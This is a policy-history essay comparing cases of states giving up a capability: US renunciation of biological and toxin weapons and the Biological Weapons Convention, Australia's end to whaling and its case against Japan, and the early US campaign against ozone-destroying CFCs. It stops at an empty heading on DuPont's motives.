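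The Pentagon's contribution came late, so Kissinger had to move the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. The correspondence appears in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to declassified records from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Pentagon had split and produced two contradictory papers. Laird's civilian office wanted to keep only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons.

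By late October the council's staff had condensed the arguments into the ten-page *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, published by the Office of the Historian. The staff reasoned that biological agents were cheap and that a small amount could cover a large area, but that nobody could confidently predict or confine their effects. The agents were also of little use for retaliation, because a government would first have to recognise that an outbreak was an attack, work out who was responsible, strike back and then wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. Agents that only incapacitate might help an attacker who struck first, but mainly against a poor country with no defences and no means of escalating. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

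The staff also thought that any industrial country could probably make such weapons, and that somebody might one day use them secretly against Americans. They reasoned that an American arsenal would not help, since the United States would be unlikely to identify the attacker, and that better public health and perhaps better warning devices would help more. This reasoning did not depend on what the Soviet Union was doing.

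The stockpile was shrinking even as officials argued over what to do, because biological agents decay and the government had stopped replacing them until the review was over.

### The Joint Chiefs stand alone

The review group met on 30 October and sent the main paper back for changes. According to the minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019), it wanted biological and chemical warfare treated separately and a decision on a treaty Britain had just proposed. If the United States kept anything beyond defensive research, it would have to oppose the British draft, according to Kissinger's notes for the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The notes also include the reassurance that, with a research base and the existing plant in readiness, the country could quickly resume making weapons. At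 this stage, Kissinger was thinking of a renunciation that kept much of the country's latent capability.

The council met on 18 November. It had four options: keep the full arsenal, keep only incapacitating weapons, do research for both offence and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option.

Wheeler argued that the weapons deterred others and gave the United States a modest ability to retaliate. He said the American programme was the only one in the non-communist world and cost little. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Without biological weapons, the United States would have to respond to a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. He admitted that he did not know what the Soviet Union had. Richard Helms, the director of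 central intelligence, had come prepared to say much the same.

DuBridge replied that the disease might take two weeks to appear and the retaliation another two. Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and said they would like to see a minimal research programme directed at defence. Later in the meeting, Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was not much disagreement. The meeting lasted less than two hours, much of it spent on tear gas, nerve gas and the Geneva Protocol.

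Nixon seems to have thought mainly about presentation. He asked for a simple and positive statement. He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department, which he said "relaxes the scientists" and would still let the government get the information it needed.

A week later he announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and confine itself to defensive research. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the formal order, added two provisions that mattered later. It required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two as separate programmes. It also allowed defensive research to include work on the offensive side of biological agents, as far as necessary to know what to defend against.

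### Why Nixon did it

In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. Trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of those in the American stockpile passed from person to person. He suggests that Nixon was sending a misleading signal to other countries that the weapons were not worth having. But officials gave one another much the same reasons in private, so they seem to have believed them, though they may have been wrong. The top-secret staff summary called the agents unreliable and hard to control, and DuBridge told the council that nobody could be sure about epidemics.

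The best-documented reason for the decision is that the weapons had little military value, whether or not they worked. Even an arsenal that could kill the population of a city could be useless to a government that had thousands of nuclear warheads for that purpose.

Biological weapons also had little support within the military. According to Meselson, the army branch that ran Fort Detrick could invent weapons but needed one of the services to want them. Commanders like to know how many aircraft a mission requires, and for most biological agents nobody could tell them. He thinks the Joint Chiefs resisted mainly because they disliked the precedent of giving anything up, and Wheeler's retreat at the council meeting suggests that he is roughly right. Nixon and the agencies also found new roles for the organisations concerned. After the announcement, several departments looked for other uses for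 the biological facilities, and Guhin told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that the agencies agreed on every phase of the plan to destroy the stocks. In 1971 the production plant at Pine Bluff passed to the health department, which turned it into a centre for toxicology. This removed most of the ability to resume production quickly that Kissinger had counted on in his notes.

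There is less evidence that Meselson's argument about a cheap weapon for poorer states influenced the decision. The argument is a case of lock-in, since a ban on cheap strategic weapons protects the countries that own the expensive ones. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". But the argument does not appear in the minutes of 18 November, and according to the staff summary, no country was known to regard biological weapons as important to its security. The evidence for this motive is mostly Meselson's memory of what he wrote to Kissinger.

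There is much better evidence that the administration wanted to protect its chemical weapons. Laird told the council that it was falling into "a bad trap" by treating chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed biological weapons then opposed chemical ones as well, and he considered those necessary for deterrence. On 9 December he asked the rest of the government to drop the term CBW. Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the stockpile for retaliation. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, so the armed services could keep using them in Vietnam. These were easier to defend once he had given up biological weapons, which the services valued least.

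As a tactic, this only partly worked. Mauroni notes that Congress and others kept treating biological and chemical weapons together, and that plans to modernise the chemical arsenal suffered. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to pay for new chemical weapons, but George H. W. Bush cancelled the programme. The United States destroyed the last of its chemical stockpile in 2023.

Nixon also gained some credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Kissinger briefed the White House staff on achievements that Nixon thought Lyndon Johnson could not have managed. Yet Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests they thought they had given up little.

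### The toxin loophole

Nixon had renounced biological weapons and kept chemical ones, but his announcement left out toxins. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but they are chemicals and cannot reproduce, so officials had to decide whether to treat them as biological or chemical weapons. On 31 December 1969 Kissinger ordered another study to settle the question.

The military case for toxins was weak. The United States held a small stock, mostly for research, and had no plant to make them in quantity. At a review meeting on 29 January 1970, Kissinger said he was not convinced of their military value. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, argued mainly that nobody knew enough about toxins to rule them out.

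The trouble was that the only practical way to make toxins was to grow the organisms that produce them. Vincent McRae, of the president's science office, warned that the United States would be going back into biological production "by the back door". The head of the government's information agency, Frank Shakespeare, thought that this would undo the effect of Nixon's announcement. Officials settled on three options and, as Mauroni's documents show, divided as follows:

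| Option | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Keep the right to make toxins by any method | Admiral Thomas Moorer, of the Joint Chiefs |
| Give up toxins grown from organisms, but keep the right to make them by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and David Packard, Laird's deputy |
| Give up all toxin weapons | Elliot Richardson at the State Department, Gerard Smith at the arms control agency, and Shakespeare |

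Kissinger's compromise would have classified a toxin as chemical or biological according to how it was made. This was logical, but the product would have been identical either way, and no outsider could have told which method had been used. Richardson and Smith argued that the compromise would also spoil the good impression Nixon had made in November and make it harder to win support for the British treaty. Kissinger worried that giving up one class of chemicals would raise the question of why the government was keeping the rest.

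On 14 February 1970 Nixon overruled him and gave up all toxin weapons. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper on the subject that quoted a *Washington Post* editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" Meselson says Kissinger told him afterwards that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. This is Meselson's own recollection of a private remark, and it makes his paper look influential. But Richardson and Smith had also made the credibility argument in writing, so it probably influenced the decision even if the paper did not.

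Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons made it harder to keep toxins. In October 1969 toxins were an obscure research item. By February 1970 they could embarrass a president who had taken public credit for giving up germ warfare, and they were of almost no use to the military. The same pressure took much longer to change policy on tear gas and herbicides, which the armed forces valued. Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with the understanding that it did not cover them. The Senate did not approve it until December 1974, after Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, had agreed to give up most first uses of both in war.

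### From renunciation to treaty

Britain had presented a draft treaty covering only biological weapons at the Geneva disarmament conference on 26 August 1969. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty banning both chemical and biological weapons, which would have required the United States to give up a chemical arsenal it meant to keep. The United States therefore supported the British draft as part of the same policy that separated its chemical and biological programmes at home. Kissinger told the British ambassador about the decision the day before Nixon announced it.

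American support was cautious at first. Kissinger advised Nixon to back the draft "in principle", subject to questions such as verification. The draft provided for no inspections and left UN agencies to investigate complaints. Some officials feared that accepting it would weaken the American case against unverifiable agreements elsewhere.

The deadlock ended in March 1971, when the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty on biological weapons alone. The two superpowers submitted matching drafts that August, and the Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It entered into force in 1975 and now has more than 180 members. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities without a peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they have. The ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the treaty does not include the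 distinction that Kissinger had recommended.

The United States gained a good deal and gave up very little by campaigning for the Biological Weapons Convention. It had already given up the weapons, so the Convention required only what it had already done, while placing rivals and poorer states under the same limit.

The treaty lacked a way to verify compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. The 1969 review suggests why American officials could accept this. If biological weapons had little military value and the United States would not answer them in kind, a country that cheated would gain little. That was a reasonable inference about the military balance, but it did not help anyone tell whether the treaty was working.

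The first known breach of Nixon's ban was by the CIA. In 1975, more than five years after the decision, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite the order to destroy them.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. While its diplomats were negotiating and signing the Convention, its leaders were preparing to expand the programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant and asked for an explanation, but the Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after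 the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Suspicion of the United States may have contributed to the Soviet programme. Wampler notes that a retired American general had written in 1964 about using biological weapons against the Soviet Union, and that the discovery of the CIA's stock and the leeway for defensive research led Soviet officials to suspect that the Americans had never stopped. He thinks such revelations were probably an important motive. The Soviet expansion was already well under way when the Church committee reported in 1975, though, so its findings could have confirmed the suspicion but cannot have started the programme.

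Regis concludes that Nixon's decision was naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker finds this too harsh, and argues that many more countries would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Neither can prove his case, since nobody knows what other governments would have done, a question Meselson called very difficult. Some countries sought the weapons anyway, including Iraq and South Africa, which ran secret programmes in the 1980s.

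The renunciation did not make the Soviet Union stop its own program, but Nixon had not based his decision on the hope that it would. He said in November 1969 that the United States would not be vulnerable to an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", and his advisers had argued that an American arsenal would be of little use even against a Soviet one. Biopreparat does not refute this reasoning, because matching it would have given the United States another way to kill people whom it could already kill with nuclear weapons. Washington did not go back to making biological weapons after Sverdlovsk or after Yeltsin's admission, when it had its best excuse to do so.

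A better objection is that the United States gave away its leverage by renouncing biological weapons. It kept its chemical stockpile, which officials in 1969 argued was a valuable bargaining counter, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 included inspections. The biological treaty took three years and had none. The comparison gives the objection some support, but by 1993 the Cold War was over and Moscow had become far more willing to admit inspectors. American chemical firms also helped. According to Meselson, they wanted to repair their reputation, and Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design the checks. It seems unlikely that keeping a few hundred pounds of biological agents would have persuaded Leonid Brezhnev to accept inspections.

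Meselson also defends treaties that have no verification, using an argument he heard from a Soviet negotiator. A committee usually decides whether to start a secret programme, and if there is a treaty, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen when other countries find out. The risk of a head of state being caught in a lie may be enough to stop the programme. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for this argument because it ran a secret programme despite the treaty, so either nobody in Moscow raised the question or raising it made no difference.

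### The attempt to add verification

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected it, and the talks collapsed. Officials doubted that the protocol could detect cheating, and they feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets and hamper biological research that the government considered defensive.

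Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, blames the American drug manufacturers' association for opposing inspections without asking its members. He recalls the head of Merck telling him over lunch, after the talks had ended, that Merck would have welcomed inspections. But one executive's opinion counts for little against an industry's, and the objection about defensive research would have remained.

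That objection went back to 1969, when Nixon's order allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents. At the toxin meeting in January 1970, Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell defensive research from the full kind, and Vannoy answered that it could not without fairly thorough inspection. The exemption had made the renunciation easy to accept, but it also made compliance hard to verify. Limits on AI research could have the same problem. The exemption also carried a risk at home. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick.

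Governments did not seriously take up verification again until December 2022, when the members of the Biological Weapons Convention put it on the agenda of a new working group to strengthen the treaty. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and in 2026 the Convention still has no verification system.

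## Australia and whaling

Australia's whaling industry had almost disappeared by the time the government decided to end it. The country's last whaling company stopped hunting in November 1978, and Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced a ban in April 1979. Governments of both main parties have since campaigned for a worldwide end to commercial whaling, and in 2010 Australia took Japan to court over Japanese whaling.

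### The last whaling company

After the Second World War the federal government set up its own whaling station near Carnarvon in Western Australia, which began work in 1950. Private companies opened others on both coasts. Most hunted humpbacks, which migrate close to the shore, until there were too few left to catch. Whalers killed nearly 12,500 humpbacks off the east coast between 1950 and 1962 and left an estimated 200 to 500 alive, according to the economist David Pannell's *Australia's position on whaling* (Pannell Discussions, 2004). The Cheynes Beach Whaling Company, at Albany on the south coast of Western Australia, survived by switching to sperm whales.

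By the 1970s the Cheynes Beach Whaling Company was the only whaling company left in Australia. It took about 600 sperm whales a year, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25 years of whale protection in Australia* (2004), and had about 100 employees. Manufacturers used sperm whale oil in cosmetics and as a fine lubricant. The oil made up nearly 80 percent of the company's whale product sales, and about 80 percent of it went to Britain, so the business depended on one product and one foreign market.

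That market was shrinking. The United States had banned imports of sperm oil in 1970, and manufacturers were turning to synthetic oils and to oil from jojoba, a desert shrub. These substitutes let buyers and governments give up sperm oil without much inconvenience, though they were not always cheaper. One British-made blend sold poorly because it cost more than the whale product, according to Papers Past's *Without whale oil*, a newspaper article from about 1980.

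### From an election promise to a ban

In 1977 protesters came to Albany, followed the company's ships out to sea in inflatable boats, and tried to put themselves between the whales and the harpoons. Bob Hunter, the Canadian first president of Greenpeace, led them. Chris Pash, a former reporter at the local newspaper, recalls in Elezovich's *Former Advertiser journalist Chris Pash reflects on reporting the end of whaling* that a poll by the paper found the town evenly divided. Pash says Fraser later told him that he had received more letters about whaling than about any other issue.

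On 9 November 1977, during an election campaign, Fraser promised an independent inquiry if he won. The same press release, *Whale Preservation and Conservation* (Fraser, 1977), reported that the company had a new one-year licence, granted on scientific advice. Fraser won, and in March 1978 he appointed Sir Sydney Frost, a retired chief justice of Papua New Guinea, to lead the inquiry. He told voters in *Electorate Talk* (Fraser, 1978) that he abhorred any activity that threatened a species with extinction, above all one "as special and intelligent as the whale". He also gave the industry's argument that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) already protected every endangered species. Governments had created the IWC in 1946 to set catch limits and manage whale stocks.

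Frost's terms of reference (Fraser, 1978) covered substitutes for whale products, the effect on Albany, relations with other countries, and how an Australian decision would affect whaling elsewhere.

Public hearings opened on 31 July 1978. That day John Saleeba, the company's executive director, announced that the company would close, calling this "an unforeseen effect of the public inquiry". He said it could not expect to make a profit in 1979. The crews kept working with fewer shifts and killed their last whale, a female sperm whale, on 20 November. They went out again the next day and caught nothing, according to the Albany Advertiser's *Event marks end to whaling in 1978* (2018).

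Frost's recommendations are dated 1 December 1978. Fraser released the report on 18 December and told parliament on 4 April 1979 that the government accepted every recommendation. The Whale Protection Act 1980 replaced a 1960 law that had regulated whaling as a business. The government also moved whale policy from the industry minister, whose department had looked after whalers, to the minister for science and the environment.

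### Frost's reasoning

The inquiry received submissions from 101 organisations and 73 individuals and consulted 28 experts overseas. Many submissions must have focused on whether whales were in danger of extinction. The philosopher Peter Singer chose to make a different case, which he describes in *Hypocrisy on the High Seas* (Project Syndicate). He argued that whales are social animals that can enjoy life and feel pain, and that they are too large to kill humanely, because an explosive charge large enough to be sure of killing a whale instantly would destroy the oil and meat. In his view, causing such suffering is wrong without a very strong reason, and people can get everything whales provide from other sources.

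Singer reports that Frost agreed. Frost called the killing methods "most horrible" and thought there was a real possibility that whales were highly intelligent. Singer had an interest in reading the report this way, but its recommendations support him. An argument based on extinction would allow whaling to resume once a species had recovered, whereas Frost wanted Australia to oppose the hunting of all whales, even those still plentiful.

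The argument that whaling is cruel also applies to whales that other countries kill. A government leaflet, *25 years of whale protection in Australia* (2004), lists Frost's ten recommendations, including that Australia ban whaling by anyone within 200 nautical miles of its coast, ban imports of whale products from 1981, stay in the IWC and seek a worldwide ban on whaling. Frost allowed for special cases, such as countries that needed whale meat for protein and communities that hunted for subsistence.

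Australia once treated whales as a resource to be harvested with care. The United States proposed a complete halt to commercial whaling at the IWC in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and lost narrowly each time. In 1974 members adopted Australia's compromise, which aimed for the largest catch each stock could sustain and immediately banned hunting the most depleted species. Fraser described the new policy as a change from "conservative utilisation" to active protection (Historic Hansard, *House of Representatives*, 1979).

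### Did economics end Australian whaling?

Pannell argues that Australian whaling ended because over-hunting had made it unprofitable, and that the ban of 1979 "was hardly a courageous decision". The dates support him about the closure. The company announced it more than four months before Frost reported and eight months before Fraser accepted the report, so the ban cannot have caused it.

Over-hunting explains the closures of the early 1960s better than it explains the 1978 closure. Cheynes Beach was still catching sperm whales, and Saleeba blamed its closure on the market for their oil. In April 1979 a Labor speaker told parliament that British buyers had placed no advance orders after a junior British defence minister announced in June 1978 that the armed forces would stop using sperm oil. The buyers apparently feared being left with stock that other bans would make unsaleable. Pash thinks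 that anti-whaling protests around the world had at least partly ruined the market, but adds that the company was barely viable anyway and that its station needed expensive repairs.

The company therefore closed for commercial reasons, but the loss of its customers had a good deal to do with politics in other countries. The inquiry may have driven more buyers away, since they could not know whether Australia would still allow whaling in 1979. But Saleeba had a motive for blaming the inquiry, because it was easier to tell shareholders that the government had unsettled the trade than that the trade was dying.

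Economics explains much less about Australia's campaign against whaling abroad. When the humpback stations closed, the government went on licensing whaling at Albany and did not ask other countries to stop. A government does not need to ban an unprofitable industry, let alone campaign against it abroad. By 1979 public opinion had changed. Suter (1982), in *Australia's new whaling policy*, credits a public campaign with convincing the government to change course, and Fraser cited community concern in Australia and overseas. He had also made an election promise and received a report recommending the new policy.

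The closure made it easier for Fraser to accept Frost's report. Sir Charles Court, the premier of Western Australia, bitterly opposed a ban, but by then he had no working company to defend. Labor supported the decision, and Fraser reminded its members that whaling had continued under their own government from 1973 to 1975. Fraser had renewed Cheynes Beach's licence in 1977, when the company still had customers, and it is unknown whether he would have accepted Frost's advice if it had kept them.

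The company's chairman, Rodney Hunt, told shareholders that Australia's quota would go back into the international pool and that "other whaling nations will take our share", as Adysti (2018) reports in *Mixed feelings in the wake of whaling industry closure*. If he was right, closing the Albany station would not save any whales. Though he did not intend it, his argument gave opponents of whaling a good reason to campaign for other countries to stop as well. By contrast, Nixon's advisers thought giving up biological weapons made sense whatever the Soviet Union did.

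### The moratorium

Four days after the announcement to parliament, Fraser promised to argue strongly for other nations to follow. At its July 1979 meeting, the IWC banned whaling by factory ships, which process the catch at sea, for every species except the small and numerous minke whale. Australia persuaded the IWC to study how a worldwide ban might work and what it would cost (Fraser, *Whaling*, 1979). Australia also sought a whale sanctuary in the Indian Ocean, which the IWC created that year. Britain, until recently the main buyer of Australian whale oil, told the meeting that it now supported a moratorium and wanted to ban imports of sperm oil (Hansard, 1979).

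In 1982 the IWC voted to set the limit for all commercial catches at zero. The decision needed a three-quarters majority, so it depended on many countries, and the United States had been pressing for it for ten years. Under the whaling convention, such a decision binds every member that does not object in time. Norway objected and still whales on that basis. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986 under American pressure.

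According to the government leaflet, 13 nations killed 28,240 great whales in 1978–79, and seven nations killed 1,866 in 2003–04. The moratorium accounts for only part of the drop, since demand for whale oil was falling anyway.

In 1996 a newly elected Australian government set up a task force to push harder for a permanent ban. The IWC was by then growing quickly, and many of the new members favoured whaling. In 2006 pro-whaling members won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. Lifting the moratorium would have taken three-quarters of the votes, so the declaration had no legal effect. The same rule blocked the South Pacific sanctuary that Australia and New Zealand proposed in 2000, which won a majority but not three-quarters of the votes.

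### The case against Japan

The whaling convention lets each member issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whales killed under these permits do not count against catch limits, and the permit holder may sell the meat. Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic in the season after it withdrew its objection, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it began a larger programme, JARPA II, with no end date and yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Around the end of 2007 Australia led international protests against the plan to kill humpbacks, and Japan suspended it.

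On 31 May 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague that hears disputes between states. Australia based its case on the whaling convention, not on its claim to the Antarctic waters where Japan did some of its whaling, which Japan does not accept. It argued that JARPA II was not research and therefore broke the moratorium.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) summarises the judgment of 31 March 2014. The judges considered whether the design of Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, and the way Japan ran it were reasonable for its stated aims. They accepted that the programme could broadly count as research and that researchers could not obtain some of the data without killing whales. They did not adopt Australia's four-part definition of scientific research, and they declined to settle what policy the world should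 have on whaling.

Japan's targets and catches did not meet that test. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales, although the aims of the two programmes largely overlapped. It had not studied whether other methods would let it kill fewer whales. After the first season it never came near its target, and in 2012–13 it killed 103 minke whales. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and no humpbacks. Yet it never revised its aims or targets, and insisted the smaller catches could still give useful results. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales.

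The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that JARPA II was not "for purposes of scientific research" and that Japan had broken the moratorium. They ordered Japan to cancel the permits and issue no more for that programme. Australia had also asked them to forbid any future permit that was not for research. The judges thought this unnecessary, because the convention already forbade such permits, and they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning.

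Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the summer after the judgment stopped its programme there. In late 2015 it began a new Antarctic programme with a yearly target of 333 minke whales. By then it had also changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about marine life, so Australia could not easily sue over the new programme.

### Japan's departure and the position in 2026

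In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the organisation on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as Australia had sought in court. However, the moratorium no longer applied to one of the main whaling countries.

Attempts to lift the moratorium continue. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda, which does not hunt whales, proposed ending it but withdrew the plan. IWC members instead passed a resolution expressing concern about whaling by Japan, Iceland and Norway, their first such statement in 23 years, according to OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*. OceanCare blamed Japan's allies for the one-vote defeat of a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary.

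Australia hosted the next meeting, in Hobart from 27 September to 2 October 2026, and an Australian, Nick Gales, chaired the IWC. Antigua and Barbuda again proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, backed by Palau, Togo and two Caribbean states. The resolution was withdrawn on the last day, and the moratorium stayed in place. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed again, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Norway's chief delegate, Petter Meier, told the meeting that the IWC's work since 1982 was an example of how not to run an international organisation. Japan, Norway and Iceland still hunt whales commercially, though Iceland is considering a moratorium, according to The Queenslander's *'Not all good news' amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026).

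### What Australia gained and what it paid

Whales have become worth more to Australia alive than dead. In 2004 the government estimated that whale watching earned $42.5 million a year directly, up from $5.3 million in 1991. In its last year, Cheynes Beach had earned about $9.6 million in 2004 prices and made a loss. Whale watching grew too late to have motivated the 1979 decision, but it has given Australia a constituency for protecting whales.

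The eastern Australian humpback population, which tourists now watch, fell to as few as about 150 in the 1960s and has since recovered to about 50,000. The country's reversal on whaling accounts for only a small part of this recovery, because humpback hunting off its coast had ended more than a decade earlier. Australia's later campaigning helped keep Japan from hunting humpbacks again.

Albany bore most of the burden when Australia stopped whaling. Pash recalls that the whaling station closed when the local economy was weak and that many workers took a long time to find other jobs. In 1979 Labor asked the government to fund a whaling museum and new industries for the town. The old station is now a museum.

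Campaigning against whaling exposed Australia to the charge of hypocrisy. Japanese critics say that Western countries treat whales as special, the way Hindus treat cows, and impose that belief on others. Singer thinks that cruelty is wrong in any culture, but that Australia is badly placed to say so while it allows hunters to kill millions of kangaroos a year.

The dispute seems to have done little damage to relations with Japan, one of Australia's largest trading partners. On 7 April 2014, a week after the judgment, the two governments announced that they had concluded a trade agreement.

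## The United States and ozone-destroying chemicals

Australia gave up whaling when its last whaling company was losing money, but the United States turned against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) while an American firm, DuPont, was the world's largest producer and demand was still growing. CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978 and then led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which governments have phased out almost all ozone-destroying chemicals.

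### The industry and the 1974 hypothesis

In the 1920s, researchers at General Motors discovered the CFCs that DuPont sold as Freon. Older refrigerants could burn or poison people, but Freon was non-toxic and cheap. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, clean electronic parts and blow foam for insulation. By the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, the company had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

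In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs slowly rise to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground. According to a 1971 estimate, losing one percent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

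Some CFCs last for a century or more, so damage would continue long after production stopped. They also spread around the world, so no country could protect its own ozone by cutting only its own emissions.

### The aerosol ban

DuPont and other chemical companies paid for several million dollars of research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont estimated that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, cites a trade magazine report from the following month in which the company's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

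Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half without waiting for the research. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate substances that might damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential products. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. The ban cost little because other propellants were available and few people depended on spray cans. As with Australian whaling, much of the market had disappeared before the law changed.

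The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or solvents, for which substitutes were harder to find, but it still hurt American producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American factories had too much capacity, that CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade, and that American companies lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. European firms took over much of that share because their governments had adopted only voluntary codes. Britain was the most reluctant to regulate, because it earned foreign currency from CFC exports and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers.

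### Industry resists further limits

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent. DuPont helped organise a trade group of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The pressure soon eased, as Ronald Reagan's administration disliked new regulation and the academy lowered its forecast in 1982 and 1983 to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but each was either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they knew in 1982.

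In 1983, after William Ruckelshaus replaced Ann Gorsuch as head of the EPA, the United States began campaigning for other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that this would have put new burdens on other countries while Americans benefited at almost no extra cost. The United States had campaigned for the Biological Weapons Convention on similar terms, after giving up its own biological weapons. European governments refused the aerosol ban, and the talks stalled.

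In 1980 the EPA formally found that CFCs from air conditioners, refrigerators and other products were a danger, which obliged it to act under the Clean Air Act. When it did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. In the settlement, the agency agreed to decide by 1986 whether to limit domestic CFC production, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

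In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. Earlier models had predicted a slow thinning of the whole layer, not a loss this fast or this large. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible, and the strongest evidence for chlorine came only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. But a hole was easier to picture than a gradual decline, and it drew public attention back to ozone loss.

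In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the science for the company. By then, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost American aerosol market. In their models, continued growth in production caused significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont let the Alliance announce its support for international limits first, then announced its own in September 1986.

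DuPont had not accepted the case for cuts and still said that CFCs posed no imminent danger at current rates of emission. Its change of position mattered because it split the industry's supporters in Washington, and because the industry now conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, which made it much harder to argue that the country could not manage without CFCs.

### Why DuPont moved

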